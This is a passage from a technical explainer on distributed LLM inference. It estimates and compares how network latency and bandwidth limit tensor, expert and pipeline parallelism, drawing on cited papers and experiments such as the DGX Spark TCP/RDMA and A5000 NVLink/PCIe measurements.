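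Moving all exchanges from NVLink to a fast data-center network makes the model 1.5 to 2 times slower, while moving them to the internet makes it 600 to 850 times slower. The data-center network's delays are of the same order as the time the chips spend reading weights. Over the internet, a single 30-millisecond round trip takes more than five times as long as reading all the weights, and the model needs 160 round trips per token.

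Larger batches would not make the internet layout practical. At 1 Gbit/s, every extra request adds 37 milliseconds of transfer to each pass, so the eight chips together could never produce more than about 27 tokens per second, however many users shared them.

Prefill depends much more on bandwidth than decode does. According to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026), an all-reduce in prefill carries N times as much data as one in decode, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt. For a 2,048-token prompt on eight H100s, the arithmetic takes about 36 milliseconds at full speed. The transfers take 21 milliseconds at 450 GB/s, 188 milliseconds at 50 GB/s and 75 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. The eight-server layout would take about four times as long as the single server to produce the first token, unless the chips overlapped some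 of the transfers with arithmetic.

### How the estimates compare with measurements

Bhimani and colleagues tested the latency term almost directly by splitting Llama-3.1-8B between two networked desktop machines. An 8-kibibyte all-reduce took 143 microseconds over TCP, the internet's standard transport protocol, and 27 microseconds over RDMA, the direct memory access that InfiniBand and RoCE provide. The model needs 64 all-reduces per token, so switching to RDMA should save 64 × 116 microseconds, or 7.4 milliseconds, per token. The measured savings were 11, 7 and 10 milliseconds for versions of the model at three levels of numerical precision. The estimate is close for such a simple calculation, though in two of the three cases something besides the all-reduces' minimum latency must also have improved.

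Erdil's numbers for exchanges between servers also roughly match measurements. Singhania and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on a supercomputer with four A100s per server. When they went from 8 GPUs to 16, or from two servers to four, communication time in a decode-heavy workload rose by a factor of about 1.6. Erdil's formula gives 20.4 microseconds per exchange for two servers and 30.4 for four, a factor of 1.5. Singhania and colleagues got no further speedup from adding GPUs beyond 16. With about 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per A100, the time-per-token formula gives 9.2 milliseconds on 16 GPUs and 8.6 on 32, so it also predicts little speedup beyond 16.

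The 15.2-microsecond figure is out of date for communication inside a server, though. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-kilobyte all-reduce on eight H200s took 5.11 microseconds with the faster of the two methods that serving programs normally use, and 2.44 microseconds with the paper's own method. Nvidia reports that newer routines in its library cut latency for small messages by up to a factor of nine, but only within a single NVLink domain.

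The chips spend 3.15 of the 5.11 microseconds on barriers rather than moving data. Barriers confirm that every chip's partial results are ready before the others read them, and that every chip has finished before the memory is reused. They are not necessarily faster on newer hardware. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, measured 2.66 microseconds for a barrier among H100s and 4.33 among the newer B300s. Both research groups save time mainly by checking readiness as part of the data transfer.

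At 5.11 microseconds per exchange, the latency in the 70-billion-parameter example falls from 2.4 to 0.8 milliseconds, and the server needs 6.1 milliseconds per token for one request. The eight-server layout is then 1.8 times slower than this server instead of 1.5, and the internet about 800 times slower instead of about 600. Software for exchanges between servers has also improved, so the eight-server gap may be smaller in practice, but software cannot shorten the time a signal needs to cross a country.

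Exchanges take noticeable time even on the fastest links. In a workload that Wang and colleagues profiled, all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds per decoding pass, or 11 percent. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture* reports a share of up to 19 percent for decode on eight GPUs. Taneja and colleagues found 30 percent for Llama-3.1-8B after removing most other overheads. Small models spend less time reading weights, so the same delays take up a larger share of the total. Going from one H200 to eight cut Llama-3.1-8B's time per token from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, a speedup of about 1.9 times.

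### The fastest group size

Adding chips shortens reading time but lengthens exchange time, so some group size must give the highest speed per user. Erdil derives this size for the two-dimensional split used in large groups, which requires four sums per layer. Each sum involves only about √*n* of the group's *n* chips. A ring of √*n* chips takes 2(√*n* − 1) steps, and Erdil assumes each step takes 1 microsecond.

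Let *R* be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and let *D* be 1 microsecond multiplied by the number of sums in a pass. With arithmetic hidden behind the reading, the formula becomes

time per token = *R* / *n* + 2*D*(√*n* − 1)

Near a group size of *n*, one more chip saves about *R* / *n*² of reading time and adds about *D* / √*n* of delay. At the best size the two are equal:

*R* / *n*² = *D* / √*n*, so *n* = (*R* / *D*)^(2/3)

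For Llama 3 70B, *R* is 42.4 milliseconds and *D* is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. This gives *n* = 133^(2/3), or about 26 chips. They would spend 1.6 milliseconds per token on reading and 2.6 on exchanges. The same calculation for other models on H100s gives these upper limits:

| Model | Maximum speed per user | GPUs at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 966 tokens/s | 11 |
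| Llama 3 70B | 234 tokens/s | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 148 tokens/s | 42 |
| PaLM 540B | 86 tokens/s | 79 |
| GPT-4 (unofficial architecture) | 56 tokens/s | 173 |

None of these groups fits in an eight-GPU server, and the assumed 1-microsecond step is too short for links between servers. Three of the five would fit in a 72-GPU rack. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia GPUs served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150, which for the larger model was not far below its limit of 234. Providers also have good reason to stay below the limits, because by the same formula eight chips would run Llama 3 70B at about 155 tokens per second, and reaching 234 takes more than three times as many chips.

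For large models, the shortest possible time per token is roughly proportional to *R*^(1/3) × *D*^(2/3). Doubling the memory bandwidth would cut it by about 20 percent, while halving the delay per step would cut it by about 37 percent. These figures apply only at the fastest group size. Smaller groups spend more of their time reading from memory, so faster memory helps them more.

Erdil's full model adds several delays, including the fixed 6.8 microseconds per exchange and about 4 microseconds to launch each computation on the GPU. For Llama 3 70B, these two delays total 320 × 10.8 microseconds, or 3.5 milliseconds per pass, and adding chips does not reduce them. With 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, the full model gives a maximum of 189 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B on 24 GPUs, 122 for Llama 3.1 405B on 48, and 215 for DeepSeek-V3 on 14. These limits are probably too low for current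 software, given how much latencies have fallen since.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, models the effect of much faster exchanges between chips. It assumes hypothetical chips with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and exchanges that take 0.2 microseconds in small groups and 1.5 microseconds in large ones. Llama 3 70B would then reach 486 tokens per second on 8 chips, about 1,200 on 32 and about 2,100 on 128. With three exchanges per layer, the 128 chips would spend 0.36 of the 0.49 milliseconds per token on synchronization. The assumed latencies are well below those Taneja and colleagues measured on real GPUs, so the speeds are best read as targets for hardware designers.

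The study also shows that a large group of chips can be faster than a small one even when exchanges are fairly slow. With a 128,000-token context, Llama 3.1 405B runs at 80 tokens per second on 8 of these chips and 743 on 128. The larger group spends about 11.7 milliseconds less per token on reading from memory. The model needs 378 exchanges per token (three in each of 126 layers), so each could take about 31 microseconds before the 128 chips became slower than the 8. A good data-center network might just stay within that limit if transfer time were negligible. A 30-millisecond round trip is about a thousand times the limit.

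A split between two chips tolerates the slowest links, because halving the reading time saves more than adding any later chip. For the 70-billion-parameter model on H100s, the second chip saves 21.2 milliseconds and adds 160 exchanges, so the split saves time only if each exchange takes less than 133 microseconds. Light in optical fiber travels about 13 kilometers and back in that time, not counting delays in network equipment. Chips with less memory bandwidth can tolerate slower links. At 1 terabyte per second, roughly the bandwidth of a high-end gaming card, the limit would be about 440 microseconds, which would still require the chips to be in the same city.

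Beyond these limits, tensor parallelism generates each token more slowly than one chip with enough memory would. An operator whose chips are too small to hold the model alone still has to split it, and pipeline parallelism is the natural alternative because it needs far fewer transfers.

### PaLM on TPU v4

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) covers many of these trade-offs for Google's fourth-generation TPU, which the team used to serve PaLM, a dense Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. Each TPU v4 had 32 gibibytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second. Its links carried 270 GB/s in a three-dimensional torus, so a group of 64 chips had no slow boundary between servers.

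They compared the communication time of two ways to split a feed-forward block, counting bandwidth but not latency. If *S* is the size of the batch's hidden states, the column-then-row split described by Shoeybi and colleagues takes

2*S* / *W*

regardless of the number of chips. Splitting each matrix along both dimensions takes

8*S* / (√*n* × *W*)

The two splits take equally long at 16 chips. At 64 chips, the two-dimensional split takes half as long as the other, because each chip handles a smaller part of the hidden state. In tests with 512 requests per batch, the two-dimensional split scaled better, although communication eventually limited both. Leaving out latency was reasonable at that batch size. PaLM 540B has a hidden size of 18,432, so *S* is about 19 megabytes and takes 70 microseconds to send at 270 GB/s, far longer than a hop between neighboring chips takes.

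With 64 chips, 64 requests and 8-bit weights, PaLM 540B took 28.5 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights accounts for only about 7 milliseconds, since the chips could together read 76.8 terabytes per second. Communication, arithmetic, reading the KV cache and other overheads took up the rest. With 16-bit weights, the time rose by 8.4 milliseconds to 36.9, while reading the larger weights should add about 7. The formula therefore predicts the effect of larger weights fairly well but leaves out most of the total time. PaLM 62B took about 11.4 milliseconds per token on 16 chips with 32 requests. The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters but took only 2.5 times as long per token, mainly because Google could spread it over more chips.

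PaLM's architecture also reduced the number of exchanges. Its attention and feed-forward blocks work on the same input in parallel, so the chips can combine both blocks' partial results in a single sum. When Pope and colleagues tested a version of the 540-billion-parameter model that ran the blocks one after the other, as is usual, each decoding pass took 14 percent longer. The model's designers have to make this change, because a company serving someone else's model cannot rearrange its blocks without retraining it.

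For comparison, they cite results for FasterTransformer, Nvidia's serving software at the time, which used at most 46 percent of A100s' arithmetic capacity with 16-way tensor parallelism and 33 percent with 32-way. They attribute the drop to communication, which fits the calculations above, though the figures alone don't rule out other causes.

### Overlap, long contexts and speculative decoding

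Erdil's formula adds communication time to reading time, which assumes the chips never do both at once. Pope and colleagues overlapped communication with computation by sending parts of a result while the chips computed the rest. Together with other low-level changes, this made their system about 1.4 times faster. Overlapping works best when each exchange comes with a lot of computation, as in prefill or with large batches. Taneja and colleagues argue that small batches involve too little computation to cover the time the exchange takes. Cutting an all-reduce into smaller pieces doesn't solve this, because each piece has its own latency.

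Chips can also load the next weights into their cache while they wait. Erdil calculates that 35 GPUs together have enough cache to hold a whole layer of Llama 2 70B, so larger groups could hide much of their latency this way. Taneja and colleagues used software that already loads some weights early, but all-reduces still took 30 percent of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Overlapping communication with reading can at most double the speed, because even with perfect overlap the time per token would be the longer of the two instead of their sum. For one request in the eight-GPU server, perfect overlap would cut the time per token from 7.7 to 5.3 milliseconds. Over the internet, the time would stay at 4.8 seconds, because overlap would save only the 5 milliseconds spent reading.

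Long contexts increase the reading time, since the chips must read each request's KV cache as well as the weights. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2 has 244 gigabytes of weights, and each request with 100,000 tokens of context adds 36 gigabytes of cache. With more than about seven such requests, the chips read more cache than weights. The number of exchanges between chips stays the same, so they take up a smaller share of each pass. In the model of Davies and colleagues, going from a 4,000-token to a 128,000-token context slows Llama 3 70B by 22 percent on 8 chips but by only about 10 percent on 128. Long contexts therefore make a somewhat slower data-center link easier to tolerate. To do the same for an internet link, reading would have to take seconds instead of milliseconds.

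Speculative decoding makes the largest difference, because it spreads the 160 exchanges over several tokens. Suppose a small model guesses *g* tokens and the large model accepts each with probability *q*. Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass of the large model as

(1 − *q*^*g*) / (1 − *q*)

With five guesses and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, this is about 3.4. More guesses bring it closer to 5 but never above it. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent for pairs of Llama models and estimates that speculative decoding can halve the time per token in a data center. This twofold speedup is less than 3.4 because the small model also takes time to produce its guesses.

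Over the internet, the small model would add little to the wait if it ran entirely on one machine. Five guesses would reduce the average wait from 4.8 to about 1.4 seconds per token, but at that acceptance rate no number of guesses could bring it below about 1 second. The eight-GPU server would still be more than a hundred times faster without speculative decoding.

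## Calculations for expert and pipeline parallelism

The largest models with published designs are now mixtures of experts. Xu and colleagues' survey of scale-up networks lists Kimi K2 at 1 trillion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Its largest dense example, Llama 3.1, has 405 billion. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini generally don't publish their architectures. Operators usually spread the experts of such a model over many chips, so most of the traffic is all-to-all exchanges instead of all-reduces.

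### One token through a layer of experts

*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's software for these exchanges. For example, a layer might have four experts, two on chip A and two on chip B, and a gate that picks two experts per token. After chip A runs attention for a token in one of its requests, the gate might pick one expert on each chip and weight them 0.7 and 0.3.

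In the dispatch, chip A writes the token's hidden state into chip B's memory, along with the chosen experts' indices and gate weights. Each chip then sorts the tokens it has received by expert, so that it reads each expert's matrices once for all the tokens that need them. It multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight. In the combine, chip A fetches chip B's result, adds its own and goes on to the next layer. If both experts had been on chip B, chip A would have sent the hidden state only once, and chip B would have added the two outputs before returning them.

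The chips wait twice. Chip B cannot start on its experts until every other chip has finished sending, and chip A cannot fetch a result until chip B has finished computing it. These waits hardly depend on the number of tokens. With a few tokens per chip, moving the data would take less than a microsecond at NVLink's full speed, but Li and colleagues report that dispatch and combine together take tens of microseconds in every layer. Their software completes the two exchanges 1.2 to 3 times faster than DeepEP, DeepSeek's own library, with the largest gains at small batches. In its low-latency mode, the receiver checks directly for the arriving data instead of waiting for a separate completion signal.

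### Why more chips raise throughput

Mixture-of-experts models need very large batches to use their weights efficiently. According to *The qs Inequality* (2026), the number of tokens processed each time an expert's weights are read is the batch size times the fraction of experts that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, besides the shared one, so a batch of 320 requests gives each expert 10 tokens on average. On an H100 with one-byte weights, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when each expert has about 300 tokens, which would require a batch of nearly 10,000 requests.

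The KV caches of 10,000 long conversations would not fit on a single chip. With expert parallelism, each chip stores only the caches of its own requests, while its experts process tokens from the whole group. The table compares two group sizes for DeepSeek-V3 with one-byte weights. It counts only the parameters in the experts, which are about 98 percent of the total.

| | 16 chips | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
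| Requests per chip | 64 | 64 |
| Requests in the whole group | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Experts per chip in each layer | 16 | 4 |
| Tokens per expert | 32 | 128 |
| Expert weights each chip reads per pass | 41 GB | 10 GB |
| Reading time at 3.3 TB/s | 12 ms | 3 ms |

Each chip does the same amount of arithmetic in both groups, but in the larger one it reads a quarter as much data. It also has 31 gigabytes more memory for caches, so it can take on more requests. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) makes the related point that DeepSeek's compressed attention allows batches large enough to bring the experts closer to their efficient operating point.

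Traffic per chip barely grows with the size of the group because, as Erdil points out, once there are more chips than active experts, adding chips does not increase the number of copies of each token. In the 64-chip group, each chip sends about 12 megabytes per layer for dispatch and combine. Splitting the same block by tensor parallelism would require an all-reduce over all 4,096 hidden states, with each chip sending about 113 megabytes. Larger groups do add synchronization overhead, as the vLLM developers note, and they may outgrow the scale-up domain. *LatentMoE* (2026) models a group of 64 GPUs so that the expert traffic fits inside one 72-GPU rack.

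### DeepSeek's speed limit

Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast DeepSeek-V3 could produce tokens if the links were the only limit. They assume one expert per chip and batches of 32 tokens per chip. For a 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapter, dispatch and combine together take

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 copies × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 µs

The bytes, copies and numbers are those used to calculate DeepSeek-V3's traffic of about 190 kilobytes per token in each layer. With one expert per chip, each chosen expert would receive 256 tokens on average, close to the efficient number.

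Each chip alternates between two such batches, and both have to use the link in every layer, so a layer takes at least twice 121 microseconds:

InfiniBand: 2 × 121 µs × 61 layers = 14.76 ms per token, or 67 tokens per second

NVL72, at 900 GB/s: 2 × 6.72 µs × 61 layers = 0.82 ms per token, or about 1,200 tokens per second

The higher speed is 18 times the lower one because the bandwidths differ by that factor. Zhao and colleagues call the higher speed purely theoretical, and the lower one also depends heavily on its assumptions. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time for InfiniBand.

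| Assumption | Time per token | Speed per user |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 14.8 ms | 67 tokens/s |
| 58 layers with experts instead of 61 | 14.0 ms | 71 tokens/s |
| 40 GB/s of usable bandwidth | 18.4 ms | 54 tokens/s |
| A newer adapter with 100 GB/s | 7.4 ms | 136 tokens/s |
| 4 copies crossing the network instead of 9 | 6.6 ms | 152 tokens/s |
| 8 tokens per batch instead of 32 | 3.7 ms | 271 tokens/s |

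The layer count is slightly wrong, because the model's first three layers are dense and need no expert exchange, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes. Zhao and colleagues use 40 GB/s as the effective bandwidth. The four copies are possible because DeepSeek-V3's gate picks experts in at most four servers, and a token can cross InfiniBand once per server and then travel over NVLink to the right chips, as it does in DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek doesn't do this when serving users, because the forwarding would take up circuits that the GPU needs for computation.

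Batch size makes the largest difference. InfiniBand allows well over 67 tokens per second if the operator gives each chip fewer requests, but each expert then processes 64 tokens per reading of its weights instead of 256, which raises the cost per token. The published figure is therefore the speed limit at an economical batch size.

For NVL72, the calculation leaves out delays that are longer than the transfers. A rack has 72 GPUs, far too few for one expert per chip, so each holds about 9.3 gigabytes of one-byte weights. Reading them once at the GB200's 8 terabytes per second takes 1.2 milliseconds, more than the 0.82 milliseconds calculated for the whole pass. Each of the two alternating batches needs its own read, which raises the total to 2.3 milliseconds and lowers the speed to about 430 tokens per second. If the fixed delays in dispatch and combine came to 20 microseconds per layer,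 at the low end of what Li and colleagues describe, 58 layers would add another 1.2 milliseconds unless some of that time overlapped with computation on the other batch.

With these corrections, the rack is at most six to eight times faster than InfiniBand at this batch size. Long contexts would narrow the gap further, because attention then usually takes most of the time, according to Zhao and colleagues.

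Speculative decoding raises the speed on both networks. DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in module that guesses one extra token, and Zhao and colleagues report that it makes generation 1.8 times faster. That would raise the speed from 67 tokens per second to about 120. But the guesses also take up places in the batch, so the 32 tokens would come from only 16 requests.

### When computation hides the exchange

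DeepSeek's later work places less emphasis on bandwidth. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, within a layer of experts, communication takes less total time than computation. The software divides the experts into small "waves" and computes one wave while the tokens for the next arrive. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong software that did not combine communication and computation in this way.

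The paper also gives a condition for hiding the exchange completely behind computation. Let *h* be the length of the hidden state and *d* the width of an expert's inner layer. Each copy of a token requires 6*hd* operations and 3*h* bytes of traffic, so the chip does 2*d* operations for every byte. *GC-MoE* (2026) also counts the scaling factors that accompany one-byte numbers, which add about 1 percent to the traffic. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *d* is 3,072, so each GB/s of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Bandwidth beyond this ratio brings little benefit.

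An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations per second on one-byte numbers, so it would need 326 GB/s of link bandwidth to stay fully busy. NVLink provides that, but a 50 GB/s adapter supplies only enough data for the chip to run at 15 percent of its peak. The gap is smaller in decode, when chips often wait for memory and run well below their peak. The condition also does not account for latency. Even when links no longer limit throughput, each token still has to wait for its own exchanges.

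Over the internet, both latency and bandwidth make expert parallelism too slow. Dispatch and combine take one round trip per layer, so with a 30-millisecond round trip, 58 layers take 1.7 seconds per token. Each token also creates about 11 megabytes of traffic. A chip with a 100 Mbit/s connection would need 0.9 seconds to send that much, which limits it to about one token per second across all its requests.

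### Latency and throughput in a pipeline

A pipeline sends much less data. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, give formulas for its speed. For one group of requests,

time per token = sum of all stage times + sum over all links of (delay + message size / bandwidth)

When several groups follow each other through the pipeline, the slowest step sets the pace:

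throughput = requests per group / longest time that any stage or link needs for one group

Chen and colleagues count the delay as part of the time a link needs for each group. That is right for software that waits for one message to arrive before it sends the next. But a long cable can carry many messages at once, so if the software sends without waiting, the delay doesn't reduce throughput, and each group occupies the link only for its size divided by the bandwidth. The calculations below assume such software.

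### A 70-billion-parameter model at four sites

Suppose four sites, each with one H100, share Llama 3 70B, and a round trip between any two of them takes 30 milliseconds. Each site holds 20 of the 80 layers. For every token, the hidden state makes three one-way trips between sites, and the chosen token then travels from the last site back to the first. These four trips take 4 × 15 = 60 milliseconds, so a single request cannot run faster than about 16 tokens per second, no matter how fast the chips are.

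Each chip adds 10.6 milliseconds to read its 35 gigabytes of weights, for 42.4 milliseconds across all four. At 100 Mbit/s, sending the hidden state three times adds another 4 milliseconds. This brings the total to 106 milliseconds per token, or 9.4 tokens per second, compared with about 24 for the same four chips in one data center.

The link's capacity is much larger than one request needs. A hidden state of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes up 16 kibibytes, so 100 Mbit/s is enough for about 760 tokens per second. vLLM sends two vectors per token, which would halve that rate. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PipeAxes* that the next layer uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the sender can add them first without losing anything. They also compress the result to about four bits per number, with only small changes in Qwen3-8B's test scores. Similar compression here would raise the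 limit to about 2,900 tokens per second.

Prompt tokens also use this capacity. If requests average 2,000 tokens of prompt and 250 of answer, only one in nine tokens on the link belongs to an answer, so a capacity of 760 tokens per second yields about 85 output tokens per second. A 2,048-token prompt occupies each link for 2.7 seconds, during which other users' tokens may have to wait.

The next table covers only decode and assumes groups of eight requests. Sending the hidden states for a group of that size over a 100 Mbit/s link takes as long as a chip takes to read its weights.

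| Connection between the chips | Requests needed to fill the pipeline | Speed per user | Total throughput | KV cache per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data center | 32 | 24 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 10 GB |
| 30 ms round trip, 1 Gbit/s | 80 | 9.4 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 25 GB |
| 30 ms round trip, 100 Mbit/s | 104 | 7.3 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 33 GB |
| 100 ms round trip, 1 Gbit/s | 192 | 3.9 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 60 GB |

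Distance immediately slows responses for every user, but total throughput stays the same as long as the operator can put more requests into the pipeline. Throughput falls once requests or memory run out, or once the groups of requests become too large for the link. A pipeline spread over long distances is therefore much better suited to processing many documents than to answering someone who is waiting.

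### What it takes to fill the pipeline

The number of requests in progress equals the total throughput multiplied by the time per token. If distance makes each token take three times as long, maintaining the same throughput requires three times as many requests in progress, each with a KV cache.

*DeServe* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of that cache for Llama 3 70B as 1.25 gigabytes per 4,096-token sequence. Each of the four sites stores a quarter of it. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has about 45 gigabytes left after loading its share of the weights, enough for 144 such sequences. The 100-millisecond pipeline in the table needs more than that, so it would not fit.

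Memory also limits throughput at shorter distances. In one data center, the operator could divide the 144 requests into four groups of 36 and produce about 3,400 tokens per second, not counting the time to read the caches. With a 30-millisecond round trip and 1 Gbit/s links, the same 144 requests would yield only about 1,300. The chips would be just as busy, but they would process groups of about 14 requests instead of 36, and reading the weights takes the same time for both group sizes. Wu and colleagues measured 66.6 milliseconds for a decoding step with one request and 80.2 with 64, so a larger group adds little time.

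Their system makes room for larger groups by moving caches to the CPU's memory while the GPU works on other requests. If *M* is the GPU memory available for caches and *g* the number of groups, each group can use

(*M* − 2*G*) / *g* + *G*

where *G* is the amount of data the connection to the CPU can move during one stage. On the H100s in the example, with 13 groups and a 64 GB/s connection, *G* is only 0.7 gigabytes and each group gains about a sixth more memory. Slower chips gain more, because their longer stages leave more time for copying. With this and better scheduling, throughput in Wu and colleagues' tests hardly changed as simulated latency rose to 256 milliseconds. *PipeMax* (2026) uses the same approach for pipelines inside a single server.

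Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run this way, because each group of requests in the pipeline must be large. To give every DeepSeek-V3 expert 128 tokens per reading, as in the 64-chip example, a group must contain 4,096 requests, so ten groups would contain about 41,000. With 4,096 tokens of context per request, the caches for all ten groups would take up 12 terabytes even with DeepSeek's compression, almost 18 times as much as the model's weights.

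## Experiments that change or measure the link

According to the calculations, a slower link should hurt tensor parallelism far more than pipeline parallelism. Two experiments from 2026 changed the link while keeping the model and the chips the same, and their results seem to conflict. On a pair of desktop computers, a better connection more than doubled tensor-parallel throughput for some versions of a model. On a server with four graphics cards, replacing NVLink with a slower link made almost no difference.

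### Two desktops, with TCP and with RDMA

Bhimani and colleagues at the University of Delaware connected two DGX Sparks with Ethernet cables, without a switch. The DGX Spark is a small Nvidia desktop machine with one GPU and 128 GB of memory. Its memory bandwidth is 273 GB/s, less than a tenth of an H100's.

The team measured the pair over TCP in July 2026. From October 31 to November 10, it ran new measurements over RDMA, which bypasses most of the operating system's network software. The table gives the whole setup's peak throughput for Llama-3.1-8B in output tokens per second. The TCP figures are the RDMA figures divided by the reported speedups.

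| Weights | One machine | Tensor parallelism, TCP | Tensor parallelism, RDMA | Pipeline, TCP | Pipeline, RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 131 | 130 | 218 | about 190 | 204 |
| 8-bit | 321 | 197 | 466 | about 415 | 439 |
| 4-bit | 390 | 205 | 529 | about 495 | 522 |

RDMA raised tensor-parallel throughput by factors of 1.68, 2.37 and 2.58, but pipeline-parallel throughput by factors of only 1.04 to 1.07. With TCP and 4-bit weights, two machines using tensor parallelism were about half as fast as one machine.

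Answers averaged 256 tokens, so dividing 256 by the throughput gives the time the pair spent per request. RDMA cut this time from 1.97 to 1.17 seconds with 16-bit weights, from 1.30 to 0.55 with 8-bit weights and from 1.25 to 0.48 with 4-bit weights. The reduction is nearly the same in all three cases, which fits the theory, because the size of the exchanges does not depend on weight precision.

Most of the saving probably came from prefill. Based on the team's timings of single all-reduces, RDMA would save about 207 milliseconds on a 1,024-token prompt. Prompts averaged 2,670 tokens, so if the saving grows in proportion to length, an average prompt would save about 0.54 seconds, or roughly 70 percent of the total saving.

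Besides RDMA, the team changed the software version, the cabling, the second machine and parts of the method between the campaigns. Throughput on a single machine stayed within about 1 percent, so the newer software did not make everything faster, but it could still have improved the exchanges between the machines.

The RDMA campaign also compared tensor parallelism with pipelining on 17 model versions of 8 to 235 billion parameters, using 1 to 64 simultaneous requests and launching each setup three times. Tensor parallelism had clearly higher throughput in 93 of 96 comparisons, and the other three showed no clear difference. For a single request, tensor parallelism cut the time per token to a median of 0.58 times that of one machine, while pipelining left it almost unchanged.

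This goes against the usual advice to use pipeline parallelism between servers, and the Sparks' slow memory helps explain why. One Spark needs about 59 milliseconds to read the 16-bit weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Tensor parallelism across two Sparks saves half of that time, and its 64 all-reduces take only about 1.7 milliseconds at 27 microseconds each. Two H100s would save 2.4 milliseconds of reading, so the same all-reduces would cancel most of the gain.

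Pipelining did better with long prompts, which vLLM cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. With *k* chunks, an ideal two-stage pipeline takes (*k* + 1) / (2*k*) of the time one machine needs, or 0.75 for two chunks and 0.625 for four. The measured ratios were 0.76 to 0.84 for two chunks and 0.63 to 0.69 for four. Tensor parallelism slowed some short prompts. With 4-bit weights, the first token after a 128-token prompt took 83 milliseconds on two machines and 37 on one.

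When a model fits on one machine, running two replicas may be better than splitting it with tensor parallelism. At 64 requests, replication had higher throughput for 11 of 13 model versions, though the team calculated the replicas' speed from single-machine measurements. At 8 requests, tensor parallelism had higher throughput for 10 of the 13.

In an earlier review of two Sparks, which Bhimani and colleagues cite, pipelining was 2.2 times faster than tensor parallelism for the model gpt-oss-120b at a batch size of 128. The review doesn't specify whether its machines used RDMA. NCCL can fall back to TCP without warning, which might explain the result, but the workloads and software also differed.

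### NVLink and PCIe on the same cards

Han and Qu (2026), in *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate*, ran two replicas of a 4-bit Llama model with 70 billion parameters on four RTX A5000s, Nvidia workstation cards with 24 gibibytes of memory each. They split each replica between two cards by tensor parallelism. Each pair of cards communicated over an NVLink bridge in one test and over PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a computer, in the other.

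Switching from NVLink to PCIe changed throughput by about 2 percent on average. With 64 requests in total, the two replicas produced 1,054 tokens per second over NVLink and 1,028 over PCIe. With eight requests, PCIe was slightly faster in one of the four tests.

On these cards, NVLink has modestly more bandwidth than PCIe, about 56 GB/s in each direction compared with 32. In a separate test, an all-reduce of 512 kibibytes between two cards took about 100 microseconds on either link. Moving the data at full speed would take about 9 microseconds over NVLink and 16 over PCIe, so most of the time went into starting and synchronizing the exchange.

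The replicas may have avoided part of that delay, because a profile showed that they used a faster shared-memory method for most exchanges. Even then, the choice of link could make little difference. With 32 requests per replica, NVLink would save about 7 microseconds on each of the 160 exchanges in a decoding pass, or 1.1 milliseconds in total. A pass took about 61 milliseconds, so the expected difference is just under 2 percent, close to the measured one.

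The number of cards in a group mattered more than the link. Two copies of a model, each split across two cards, were about 7 percent faster on average than one copy split across all four. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model ran only 1.4 to 1.6 times faster on four cards than on one. With 64 requests, communication took up to 5.8 of the 14.6 milliseconds in each pass.

Han and Qu could not test four cards on one fast switch because each bridge joins only two cards. They also used very short prompts, averaging about 12 tokens, so their results provide almost no information about prefill.

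### Fixed delay and bandwidth

These experiments gave different results because the differences between the links were not the same. On the Sparks, RDMA cut the time of a small all-reduce by about four fifths and raised all-reduce bandwidth by a factor of 2.4 to 9 for the message sizes typical of decode. The long prompts could also use the extra bandwidth. On the A5000s, the fixed delay was about the same for both links, and almost all the messages were small.

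Faster GPUs show the same pattern. Mirzaei and Mitra ran Qwen2.5-32B on eight A100s joined by NVLink, with prompts of 1,000 tokens and batches of up to 128 requests. All-reduces in prefill reached about 250 GB/s, but those in decode leveled off at about 150 GB/s. Since prefill moved data faster over the same links, link capacity cannot have been the limit in decode. Mirzaei and Mitra attribute the difference to the time needed to start and synchronize each exchange.

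Decode reportedly used 25 percent of NVLink's bandwidth, but that share is calculated against 600 GB/s, the total for both directions. If the measurements count only one direction, the share is about 50 percent. Either way, communication took 30 to 40 percent of decode time in the larger groups, even though the links had spare capacity.

Chiu (2026), in *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall*, separated the fixed delay of an all-reduce from the delay that grows with message size, using four H100s. With large messages, all-reduces reached 366 GB/s, 77 percent of what the links could carry. Below 64 kilobytes, an all-reduce took about 23 microseconds whatever its size. For a model with 160 all-reduces per token, that adds up to 3.7 milliseconds per token, which would limit speed to about 270 tokens per second even if computation took no time.

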